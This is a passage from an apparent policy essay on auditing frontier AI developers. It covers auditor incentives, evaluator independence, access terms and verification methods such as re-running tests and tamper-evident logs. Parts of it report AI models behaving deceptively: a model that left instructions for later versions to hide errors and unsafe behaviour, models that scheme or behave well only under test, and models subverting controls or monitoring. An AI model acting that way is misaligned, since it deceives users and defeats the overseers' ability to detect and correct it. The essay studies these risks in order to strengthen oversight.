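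Repeat checks also suit a small market if a skilled team that isn't competing for the audit work can do them. Suppose a second team re-examined a random 20% of the auditor's files and always noticed what she had left out. Her expected loss from concealment would be at least $20 million, more than the $15 million she would gain. In Gujarat, engineering colleges had the skills and weren't trying to win the audit work themselves. A government institute or a university might do the repeat checks for AI. The second team would need access to the same secrets as the first, which developers would resist.

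The accuracy bonus is the least promising for AI, because a second team of auditors can't settle how dangerous a model is. If auditors earned more by agreeing with that team, they might try to guess its opinion. A bonus could work for narrow facts, such as how many times the developer ran a test or which version of the model it used.

### Why bounties can ruin the market

A government might prefer to pay auditors only for the violations they catch, so that it spends nothing on those who find none. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) warns that this can prevent a lasting market for AI audits from forming. Its model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools and staff, and companies can see that choice before deciding how safely to behave. Under the model's main settings, a good auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies but loses 1 unit of money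 without government help, while a poor auditor catches none and breaks even.

Over a wide range of risks, a company behaves safely if its auditor is good and unsafely if its auditor is bad. The table shows what the auditor earns in each case when the government pays 1.2 units.

| Government's payment | Good auditor, safe company | Poor auditor, unsafe company |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
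| 1.2 unless the auditor missed an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a good auditor loses money because she deters the company and has nothing to catch. She stops investing, and the company becomes unsafe again. The second scheme, "Vigilant Incentives", pays her for deterring the company, and the government takes the money back if it discovers she let an unsafe company through. This works whenever the payment exceeds the extra cost of being a good auditor, which is 1 unit here.

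Bova and his co-authors then simulated what happens when auditors and companies copy whichever of their peers are doing best. Bounties had almost no effect on safety. Under Vigilant Incentives, many auditors invested and unsafe behaviour became less common, though some auditors grew complacent when companies were behaving safely, and companies took advantage. Combining the two schemes did worse than Vigilant Incentives alone. They add that a bounty gives auditors a reason to exaggerate, and that a reputation for catching companies can act like a bounty if it brings in future work.

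The reasoning is persuasive, but the second scheme only works if the government can find out what auditors missed. An accident might reveal an unsafe product, but a false test result can stay hidden permanently. Random repeat checks like those in Gujarat would help uncover false results. The benefits were also weaker when the authors concentrated the AI market in about ten companies, which is closer to the real market. An auditor who could lose her whole income through one mistake might also choose another profession.

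An auditor could earn the Gujarat bonus as easily at a clean plant as at a dirty one, so it avoids the fault of bounties, which pay auditors only for finding problems. A similar bonus for AI auditors would reward careful work and a complete report, whatever they found.

### The evaluators of late 2026

The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. CNBC describes them as mostly nonprofits. METR, the best known, runs on donations, including grants from Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR raised $71 million in six months. METR takes no payment for assessing developers' risks and says it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It does accept access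 and large amounts of free computing credits.

Apollo Research generally asks the organisation it assesses to pay the market rate. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), its fee never depends on the outcome, it accepts no grants or investments from those it evaluates, and it excludes staff with a financial interest. These rules prevent crude bribery, but the client can still hire someone else next time. Charging fees also makes the auditor less dependent on donations, which may stop when donors' interests change.

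Large consultancies such as Accenture can supply staff faster than either. They also have many other clients, so losing the developer would hurt them less. But those clients may include the developer's customers, partners and competitors.

All auditors need people who understand frontier AI, and developers want to hire the same people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite successful fundraising. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, but as a nonprofit, METR cannot offer shares. METR's hiring trouble suggests that a pooled fund alone may not quickly produce more auditors, and that training people will matter at least as much as funding.

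### METR's ties to the people it assesses

METR has said that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR therefore cannot act as a check on Anthropic. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would have a conflict of interest. He also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

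Other critics focus on donors and careers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI risk. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how people move between evaluators, their funders and AI companies. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, one of these organisations, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

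These criticisms suggest different biases. An evaluator with a friend at Anthropic might be too lenient, while a donor who fears AI might prefer alarming results. A donor who also owns shares in a developer could push either way. These biases won't necessarily cancel out.

METR responds in part that it discloses its conflicts of interest and has a policy for limiting them. It has acknowledged that free computing credits and access to unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has argued that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models, so METR needs staff who might otherwise work for those developers. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess during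 their careers.

METR's record counts in its favour. In 2026, METR publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning about automated research, which a captured evaluator would be less likely to do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI allowed it more editorial independence than in earlier projects. But an evaluator could criticise weak arguments in public and still be slow to suspect a friend of lying. Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer, because METR can't resolve it by changing its own behaviour.

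### Proposals for making auditors independent

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. In 2025 they calculated that if each developer contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the largest would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would move to a different company after a set period. Under this arrangement, an assessor's income would not depend on satisfying any one developer. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund. This is practical, but the developers could still stop paying together, which a compulsory levy would prevent.

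A public body could instead assign auditors, by lottery or according to their skills. It would have more authority over developers than a private fund, and it could require them to give auditors access, which neither funding nor a lottery can do. But officials might favour evaluators they found politically agreeable, and attacks on METR's donors make that a realistic worry. The body could reduce this risk by publishing its criteria and choosing at random from all the evaluators who met them.

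Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors and those with obvious conflicts of interest. Illinois will set requirements of this kind, and California has considered a registry. But Gujarat already certified auditors and threatened them with expulsion before the experiment, and they still invented data because the regulator hardly reviewed their reports. Gujarat's three-year limit on working for the same plant didn't stop them either, which suggests that rotating auditors is a weak remedy if clients still choose the next one.

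A voluntary standard, AEF-1, already asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and the conditions of their work. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's employment check leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard can't address an evaluator's fear of losing future access. Better rules could close most of these gaps, but the last would remain as long as developers can choose whether to grant access.

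Cooling-off periods would stop an auditor from joining a developer soon after assessing it, but they could worsen the shortage of staff. If an evaluator could earn $500,000 a year more at a developer (an illustrative figure), a two-year ban might cost her $1 million, which may deter her from ever becoming an evaluator. A shorter ban covering only the developer she had assessed, combined with a rule against discussing jobs during an audit, would cost her less and still remove the most direct temptation.

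Auditing the auditors would make the other remedies more effective. After Enron, Congress put the auditors of listed companies under a nonprofit board that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and fines them. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the board has to counteract the auditors' incentive to please their clients. For AI, a supervisor could redo a sample of the auditor's checks, as in Gujarat. It could also plant a false record with the developer's help and see whether the auditor reports it, similar to a scheme the economist David Rahman proposed in 2012. This would test both whether the auditor can recognise a misreport and whether she is willing to report it.

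### The case for letting developers choose

A developer usually knows better than an official which evaluator can test a model's knowledge of viruses and which can attack its monitoring systems. If a public body chose an unsuitable evaluator, the audit might be independent but miss the danger. An auditor who returns every year also learns how the company stores its records, and some of that knowledge is lost when the auditor changes.

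Security is another reason to let developers choose their auditors, since a developer that has to admit an auditor it doesn't know can't be sure how well that person will protect its secrets. A developer can also hire someone it trusts within days, whereas a public body might need months to run a fair selection. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, outside investigators were at OpenAI within weeks because the company could invite them itself.

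These reasons apply more strongly to people who help a developer find its mistakes than to an auditor who checks whether it is lying. A law could let developers choose their own testers but have a public body assign the auditor who checks what they report. A developer could still reject an assigned auditor on security grounds, but it would have to give its reasons in writing and accept another auditor from the same list.

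## What access auditors need and what they have been given

A well-paid, independent auditor can still certify a false claim if she never sees the record that contradicts it. Access affects two of the four factors in detection. It raises coverage by adding activity to the audit frame, and sensitivity by giving her more ways to recognise a misreport in the files she opens. The access she should ask for depends on the kind of misreporting she suspects, because a deleted test and a delayed incident report leave traces in different places.

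### Which records expose which misreport

| Access | What it can expose | What can still stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released model | A test so weak that an outsider easily beats its result | Discarded runs, and models that only employees use |
| Earlier versions of the model | A tested version that differs from the released one; dangerous behaviour that later training covered up | Why the company chose that version |
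| Model internals | A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test | How the company reported its own tests |
| Test logs | Missing tests, selection of the best run, poor tools or too little time | Tests on machines that keep no logs |
| Training records | False statements about how the company trained the model | Whether anyone knew they were false |
| Internal messages | Knowledge that a claim was false; a threshold reinterpreted after the result came in | Anything staff said aloud |
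| Staff interviews | Tests and projects missing from every list | What staff don't know or are afraid to say |
| Incident files | Late reports, and escapes the company never mentioned | Incidents nobody noticed |

Even an auditor with full access to the model could not tell from studying it whether the developer had run a test once or five times. If her score was worse than the published one, the developer could attribute the difference to chance or to a different testing method.

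Suppose, for illustration, that by querying the model alone the auditor would recognise 10% of cases in which a developer had picked its best run. With the test logs she would recognise 70%, and with the messages about the discarded runs as well, 85%. If the other three factors stay as they were in the main example, the expected penalty is $17 million with queries alone, $121 million with logs, and $147 million with logs and messages. The developer gains $100 million by misreporting, so giving the auditor the logs is enough to deter it.

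Logs are also easier for a developer to hand over than most other records. They reveal less about how to build a model than training records do, and reading them doesn't intrude on anyone's conversations. It seems sensible for an auditor to start with logs and then ask for messages about any runs that look odd.

### Levels of audit and levels of access

Brundage and his co-authors sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence a reader can place in the result. A level 1 audit covers a particular system over a limited period, and auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. At level 2, they get more non-public information and look further into how the company operates. Levels 3 and 4 are for cases where the company may be trying to deceive them. At level 4, auditors verify claims continuously, so the company does not go unchecked between audits. Brundage and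 his co-authors want level 1 to be the baseline for frontier developers and level 2 to be the near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

Only the top two levels are meant to withstand deception, and neither is feasible yet. Current audits might still deter a dishonest developer, because an audit doesn't have to rule out deception to deter it. In the main example, the auditor misses nearly nine in ten misreports, and the developer still does better by telling the truth.

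A preprint from January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, deals with a narrower problem. The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate access" without specifying what that is. The preprint separates access to the model, information about the model, and time, and then proposes three levels:

- At AL1, the evaluator has black-box access, which means she can send the model questions and read its answers, and she gets minimal information about it.
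- At AL2, she has grey-box access, which adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. She also gets substantial information.
- At AL3, she has white-box access to the model's internals and comprehensive information.

The authors believe these levels correspond to the Code's different standards of access, though they expect the standards may change. With more access, evaluators should be less likely to conclude wrongly that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

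A high rating on one scale does not guarantee a high rating on the other. An evaluator with AL3 access might examine a model thoroughly and still offer only low assurance about the company, because she had not seen the company's own test logs. When a developer announces "deep access", it helps to ask whether that means access to a model or to records of what people did.

### Models the public never sees

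An auditor who tests only the released model will miss whatever the developer does with its unreleased ones. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing before release is not an adequate framework.

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, estimated, for example, that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had reported 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It matters more that Anthropic had unreleased models and was using them heavily. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic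 using AI to speed up its own development?*, and employees credited its most capable internal model with large gains in their productivity.

Testing a model's final version can also fail to show how it came to behave well. Apollo Research argues that such tests will not be enough to assess scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. A model that schemed early in training might learn to hide it if the training punished only the visible signs, and its final version could then pass every test. Apollo wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments", examining earlier versions of the model, its training transcripts, tasks and rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

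During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI disclosed this itself. Otherwise, an auditor who could question the released model but not read its training records would have had little chance of finding out.

Developers could tell the public much more about internal use without giving away how their models work. For each unreleased model that employees use, a developer could publish:

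- when it finished training, and when employees began to use it
- which safety tests it had been through by then
- what it may do without a person's approval, such as changing code or starting a training run
- how much of its activity the company monitors
- any incidents, including those that did no harm

Competitors would want some of this information because it would show how far ahead a rival's internal models are. A developer could publish the dates three months late, or give them to an auditor and publish the rest. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public doesn't receive these summaries, and they cover only assessments that developers have made.

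An auditor needs the same list for a different reason. In the displacement example, an internal project was the easiest place to hide a test. If the developer has to name every model its employees use, it can't hide one without making a false statement to the auditor as well as omitting a record.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already tested several Claude models before it reviewed its first Anthropic risk report in 2025. For that review, METR says, Anthropic supplied existing internal materials, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. METR marked where its conclusions depended on this non-public evidence, so readers can see how much they have to take on trust.

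The reviews became more systematic in 2026. In March, METR (2026) compared the unredacted sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 with the public version and judged the redactions against four criteria. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of the February risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions for its work on that report. METR reviewed one section of the August report in October and another in November.

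Anthropic's argument in the February report relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR was able to publish this criticism, which is a point in favour of the arrangement. An outsider with only a summary of the survey could not have made the criticism with the same authority.

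Reviewing a report is a limited check because the developer decides what the report covers. METR can ask about things the report leaves out, and evidently does, but it has to think of them first, and the company's answer is another safety claim that somebody would have to check. Such a review is therefore much more useful for finding weak arguments than for finding a test that the report never mentions.

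### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

For the research study, METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, saw data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed employees. Infobae reports that METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this figure was uncertain.

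Access to raw data let METR discount some of the more dramatic productivity estimates. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees had given their answers little thought and because an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. If Anthropic had published only the polls, outsiders would have had nothing to compare them with.

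Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Readers are told that METR saw no major obstacle to continued acceleration, but not why it reached that conclusion.

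The conclusions still became public, and one may prove awkward for Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the study and Anthropic's safety framework, the company seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in research. Anthropic had said it would publish its own account of where it stood. Developers have less room to interpret a threshold in their own favor when they have to respond to an outsider's interpretation.

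This study is the closest thing so far to a first report from an embedded team. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, responded that the work began well before the company promised to admit embedded evaluators and was separate from that promise, ETV Bharat reports. But METR's staff spent eleven weeks working with the company's internal data, so the study is a fair preview of what embedded evaluators might produce. METR set out to measure the pace of research, so the study does not establish whether Anthropic reports its safety tests truthfully.

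### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced three tiers of outside evaluator. First-tier evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. Reuters reports that METR was the only evaluator in the third tier.

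Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR can publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto these assessments, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

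These are the best terms any developer has announced for detecting misreporting, mainly because METR can investigate incidents and practices without waiting for Anthropic to report on them. How well they work depends partly on whether employees feel free to talk and how broadly Anthropic's lawyers interpret the three forbidden categories.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also at an early stage.

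According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluating frontier models well requires expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restriction. A first-tier evaluator does not meet all four conditions. Anthropic says this is because new evaluators have to learn how its models operate and build a working relationship with the company. That is reasonable for a few months, but a developer could keep an awkward evaluator in the first tier indefinitely. A fixed limit on time in that tier would help prevent this.

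Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, doubts that the top tier is enough either. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, adding that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with what they receive. He is right that they can't read everything, but deterrence doesn't require it. In the main example, the auditor needs to examine only a quarter of the files in the frame, provided she draws them at random and the developer can't guess which. Krell's warning matters more if the six spend their time on whatever employees bring them, since those are the files the company is least worried about.

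### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI says outside testers have studied early versions of its models since GPT-4. On 16 November 2026 it announced agreements with four organisations, which it calls embedded assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible.

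Apollo Research has the most detailed agreement. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If all six work full time, they will have about 500 working days, compared with a total of 18 for the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

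Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

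METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It will be able to set its own priorities within that run, question different versions of the model, and read training transcripts and monitoring records. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. METR had just finished a three-week exercise on that subject with Redwood Research, which it published in October.

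Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after training. Of the four projects, this one comes closest to checking whether OpenAI's published results are credible, because it examines the quality of the company's own tests. But Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

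Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. This work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, which seems right. Goodfire could make OpenAI's models safer without checking any of OpenAI's claims about them.

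The most substantial arrangements differ as follows.

| | METR's research study at Anthropic | METR's employee-level access at Anthropic | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about models subverting controls |
| Staff and time | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months |
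| Systems | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams use | Selected models, code and datasets, and training results |
| Employees | Interviews | Employees may share information as with a colleague | Authorised employees, whom OpenAI selects |
| Publication | METR's own conclusions | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
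| Redactions | Any non-public information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence |
| Payment | None | None | Apollo generally charges the market rate |

In a smaller exercise between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents inside their companies. METR said none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. METR has also received access and free computing credits from xAI. A month-long exercise that a company agrees to in advance is useful for assessing a known risk, but it gives an evaluator few chances to find something they weren't looking for.

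### What the evaluators asked for

METR published its own proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It divides the work into three assessments. The first covers a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. The second covers whether the developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and the third covers how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. METR wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also said evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

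Anthropic's terms for METR are fairly close to this, but OpenAI's are not. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. Auditors can't tell from a single training run, even the largest, whether a problem is typical of the company.

Apollo got more of what it had asked for. It wanted outsiders to see earlier versions of models, training transcripts and rewards, and OpenAI has agreed to provide these for selected models in a pilot. The technical evidence this covers comes close to what Apollo proposed for a training-run assessment. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

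Publication was the hardest point to negotiate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. In September, Amodei had said that evaluators should publish without editorial control, and OpenAI had said that they should have "editorial independence". Either the people drafting the contracts had not been told of these positions, or they found them difficult to put into practice. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential"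 were defined broadly enough, a developer could use such a clause to veto publication.

### The dispute over "employee-level" access

Critics say the November terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

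OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can use an existing process to get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

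Mowshowitz welcomed the program because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it and the assessors are credible. But he concluded that it does not meet Altman's pledge, and noted that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord without mentioning the pledge. The critics are right about the phrase, because an employee doesn't need the company's permission each time a colleague from another team wants to talk. The lack of standards is also a poor excuse, since Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier.

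The restriction on conversations probably weakens deterrence the most, because an employee can tell an evaluator about a test that isn't on any list. In the displacement example, a misreport outside the audit frame had a 3% chance of leading to a penalty through a leak, and 8.3% would have been enough to deter it. If ten employees know about the misreport and 80% of leaks lead to a penalty, each employee's chance of telling someone would have to rise from about 0.4% to 1.1%. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that having a trusted evaluator on site could raise the chance of a leak enough to deter the misreport. That is much less likely if employees know that OpenAI will hear about the conversation first.

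Letting the company choose the interviewees has a similar effect. If 500 people work on a model and ten of them know about a misreport, an evaluator who interviews 20 people at random has a 34% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the company chooses the 20, the chance can be zero. Apollo may suggest candidates, but this helps only if it already has some idea whom to ask for. OpenAI could keep its list of approved employees for discussions of sensitive technical details and let Apollo pick some interviewees at random for everything else.

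Under another of its terms, Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the company would have to answer for. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also puts the company in a difficult position if a rumour is true, because a false attestation would be much easier to punish than a vague sentence in a system card. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

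The grounds for withholding information are more worrying. OpenAI may refuse Apollo a record if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, though it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. But only OpenAI knows what is in the record, so Apollo can't tell whether a refusal is honest. This is Dye's problem again, in which those with something to hide can stay silent because silence may also have an innocent reason. OpenAI could partly remedy this by logging each refusal with its reason and letting someone both sides trust inspect a few of the withheld records at random.

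### What access costs a developer

Developers have good reason to worry about giving auditors access. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and others later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds secrets from several developers would be an attractive target, and a nonprofit is unlikely to have a frontier developer's security budget.

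Suppose each embedded evaluator adds a 0.5% chance per year of a leak that would cost the developer $1 billion. Six evaluators would add an expected cost of about $30 million a year. These numbers are invented, but an honest developer that believed them would have a good reason to refuse embedded evaluators. A refusal is therefore only weak evidence of misreporting, and a voluntary system will lose some honest developers as well as dishonest ones. Having evaluators work on the company's laptops, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, lowers the risk of a leak without hiding anything from the evaluators.

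Some other precautions would reduce the value of the audit. Reuters reports that the developers discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams at work. An observer might stop an evaluator from copying a file, but few engineers would report a deleted test with an observer present. The developers also discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. This rule is easier to defend for individuals than for whole organisations, because there are few organisations like METR, and it would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

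Trade secrets are the most difficult case because the same facts often matter to both competitors and the public. Details of what speeds up Anthropic's research would help its rivals, but they are also the best evidence of how quickly the danger is growing. Excluding model architecture from METR's access raises a similar problem. If a developer changed its design so that a model did more of its reasoning without writing it out, tests that rely on reading the reasoning would become less trustworthy, and an evaluator who couldn't see the design might not realise. The evaluator could ask the company to attest to whether it had made such a change.

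Developers have a good legal reason to withhold privileged documents. Under American law, a company that voluntarily shows an outsider its confidential exchanges with its lawyers may lose the right to keep them from an opponent in court. OpenAI, which California is suing, has to consider that risk. But the privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so a test log doesn't become privileged just because someone emailed it to the legal department. An evaluator who is told that a file is privileged should ask for the original record the lawyers were advising on.

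## Methods for checking claims and finding unlisted activity

An embedded evaluator works mostly from the company's own records, so she needs to know whether each reported result is true and whether the company has omitted any. Most technical methods check only whether a reported result is true. For example, a mathematical proof can establish that a model scored 40% on a test of dangerous capabilities without showing that it scored 70% in four earlier runs.

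### Re-running a sample of tests

The simplest way to check a score is to run the test again. The auditor needs the model, the questions, the settings and the developer's record of the answers. Suppose the developer altered 50 of 1,000 recorded answers. If the auditor re-runs 60 questions chosen at random, there is a 96% chance that they include at least one altered answer, and the check costs 6% as much as the whole test. Evaluators already test frontier models, so model size is no obstacle, though repeating a test in which an AI agent works for hours is expensive.

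When an auditor reruns a model to check a reported answer, the new answer may differ even if the report was honest, because models often choose their words partly at random and small differences between chips can change the result. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper about treaties between states, suggest either removing this variation or measuring how large it normally is. They think hardware randomness can be controlled with little overhead when a model is answering questions. They also warn that a developer could supply code that switches to a safer model whenever it receives a safety question. Reading the code and running the model on a machine the auditor controls would make that harder.

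Re-running a test can also reveal that a published score was unusually low. In an earlier example, a model exceeded a danger threshold in 70% of runs, but the developer ran the test five times and reported the lowest score. An auditor who ran it ten times would expect about seven results above the threshold. She would then know that the published score was unrepresentative, but not that the developer knew it, because a developer that ran the test only once could have got a similarly low score by chance.

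### Registering tests before they run

Registration helps auditors tell whether a result reflects luck or selective reporting. Before a test, the developer tells the auditor which version of the model it will use, what tools and time the model will have, how many runs there will be, what score would count as dangerous, and what would justify discarding a run. Medical researchers register clinical trials for much the same reason. If a developer registers five runs and reports one, the auditor knows to ask about the other four. Registration requires little more than staff time and works for a model of any size.

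Registering a test in advance proves that the plan came before the official result, but not that the developer had never tried the test in private. A developer could wait to register a test until it expected to pass. To make rehearsals less useful, the auditor can choose some of the questions after the developer has committed to a fixed version of the model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds this order into its method so that the developer can't train the model on the auditor's questions. Rehearsing with similar questions would still give the developer a good idea of the result.

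Engineers would probably test less if they had to register a plan for every test. It seems better to require registration only for tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or tests that will appear in a system card, and to log the rest automatically.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A log is useful to an auditor only if the developer can't secretly rewrite it before the audit. A hash function makes rewriting detectable by turning a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

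Suppose a developer has 1,024 test records at the end of January. It adds a random number to each, so that nobody can identify a record by guessing likely scores, and computes a fingerprint for each. It combines the fingerprints in pairs and computes a fingerprint for each pair, which leaves 512. After ten rounds of pairing, one fingerprint remains, and the developer sends it to the auditor. This fingerprint is a commitment, because it ties the developer to all 1,024 records without revealing any of them.

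In July the auditor picks record 417 at random. The developer gives her the record and the ten other fingerprints she needs to recompute the final one. If her result matches the final fingerprint from January, the record hasn't changed since. If the developer had lost or altered 20 of the records and she asked for 100 at random, she would have an 87% chance of requesting at least one of those 20.

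The same structure, a Merkle tree, can cover the internal steps of a model's calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a complete calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and proving each selected value in a few thousandths of a millisecond. The paper compares this with zkLLM, which proves the whole calculation and took 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The faster method checks only selected values, so it has a good chance of catching a false calculation but could miss one.

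Fingerprinting ordinary test logs takes very little computing, whatever the size of the model. But a commitment only shows that a record hasn't changed since its fingerprint was sent. The record could already have been false by then, and a test that nobody logged leaves no fingerprint. A developer that sends fingerprints once a quarter has up to three months to alter its logs first, so the testing software should write the log automatically and send a fingerprint every hour.

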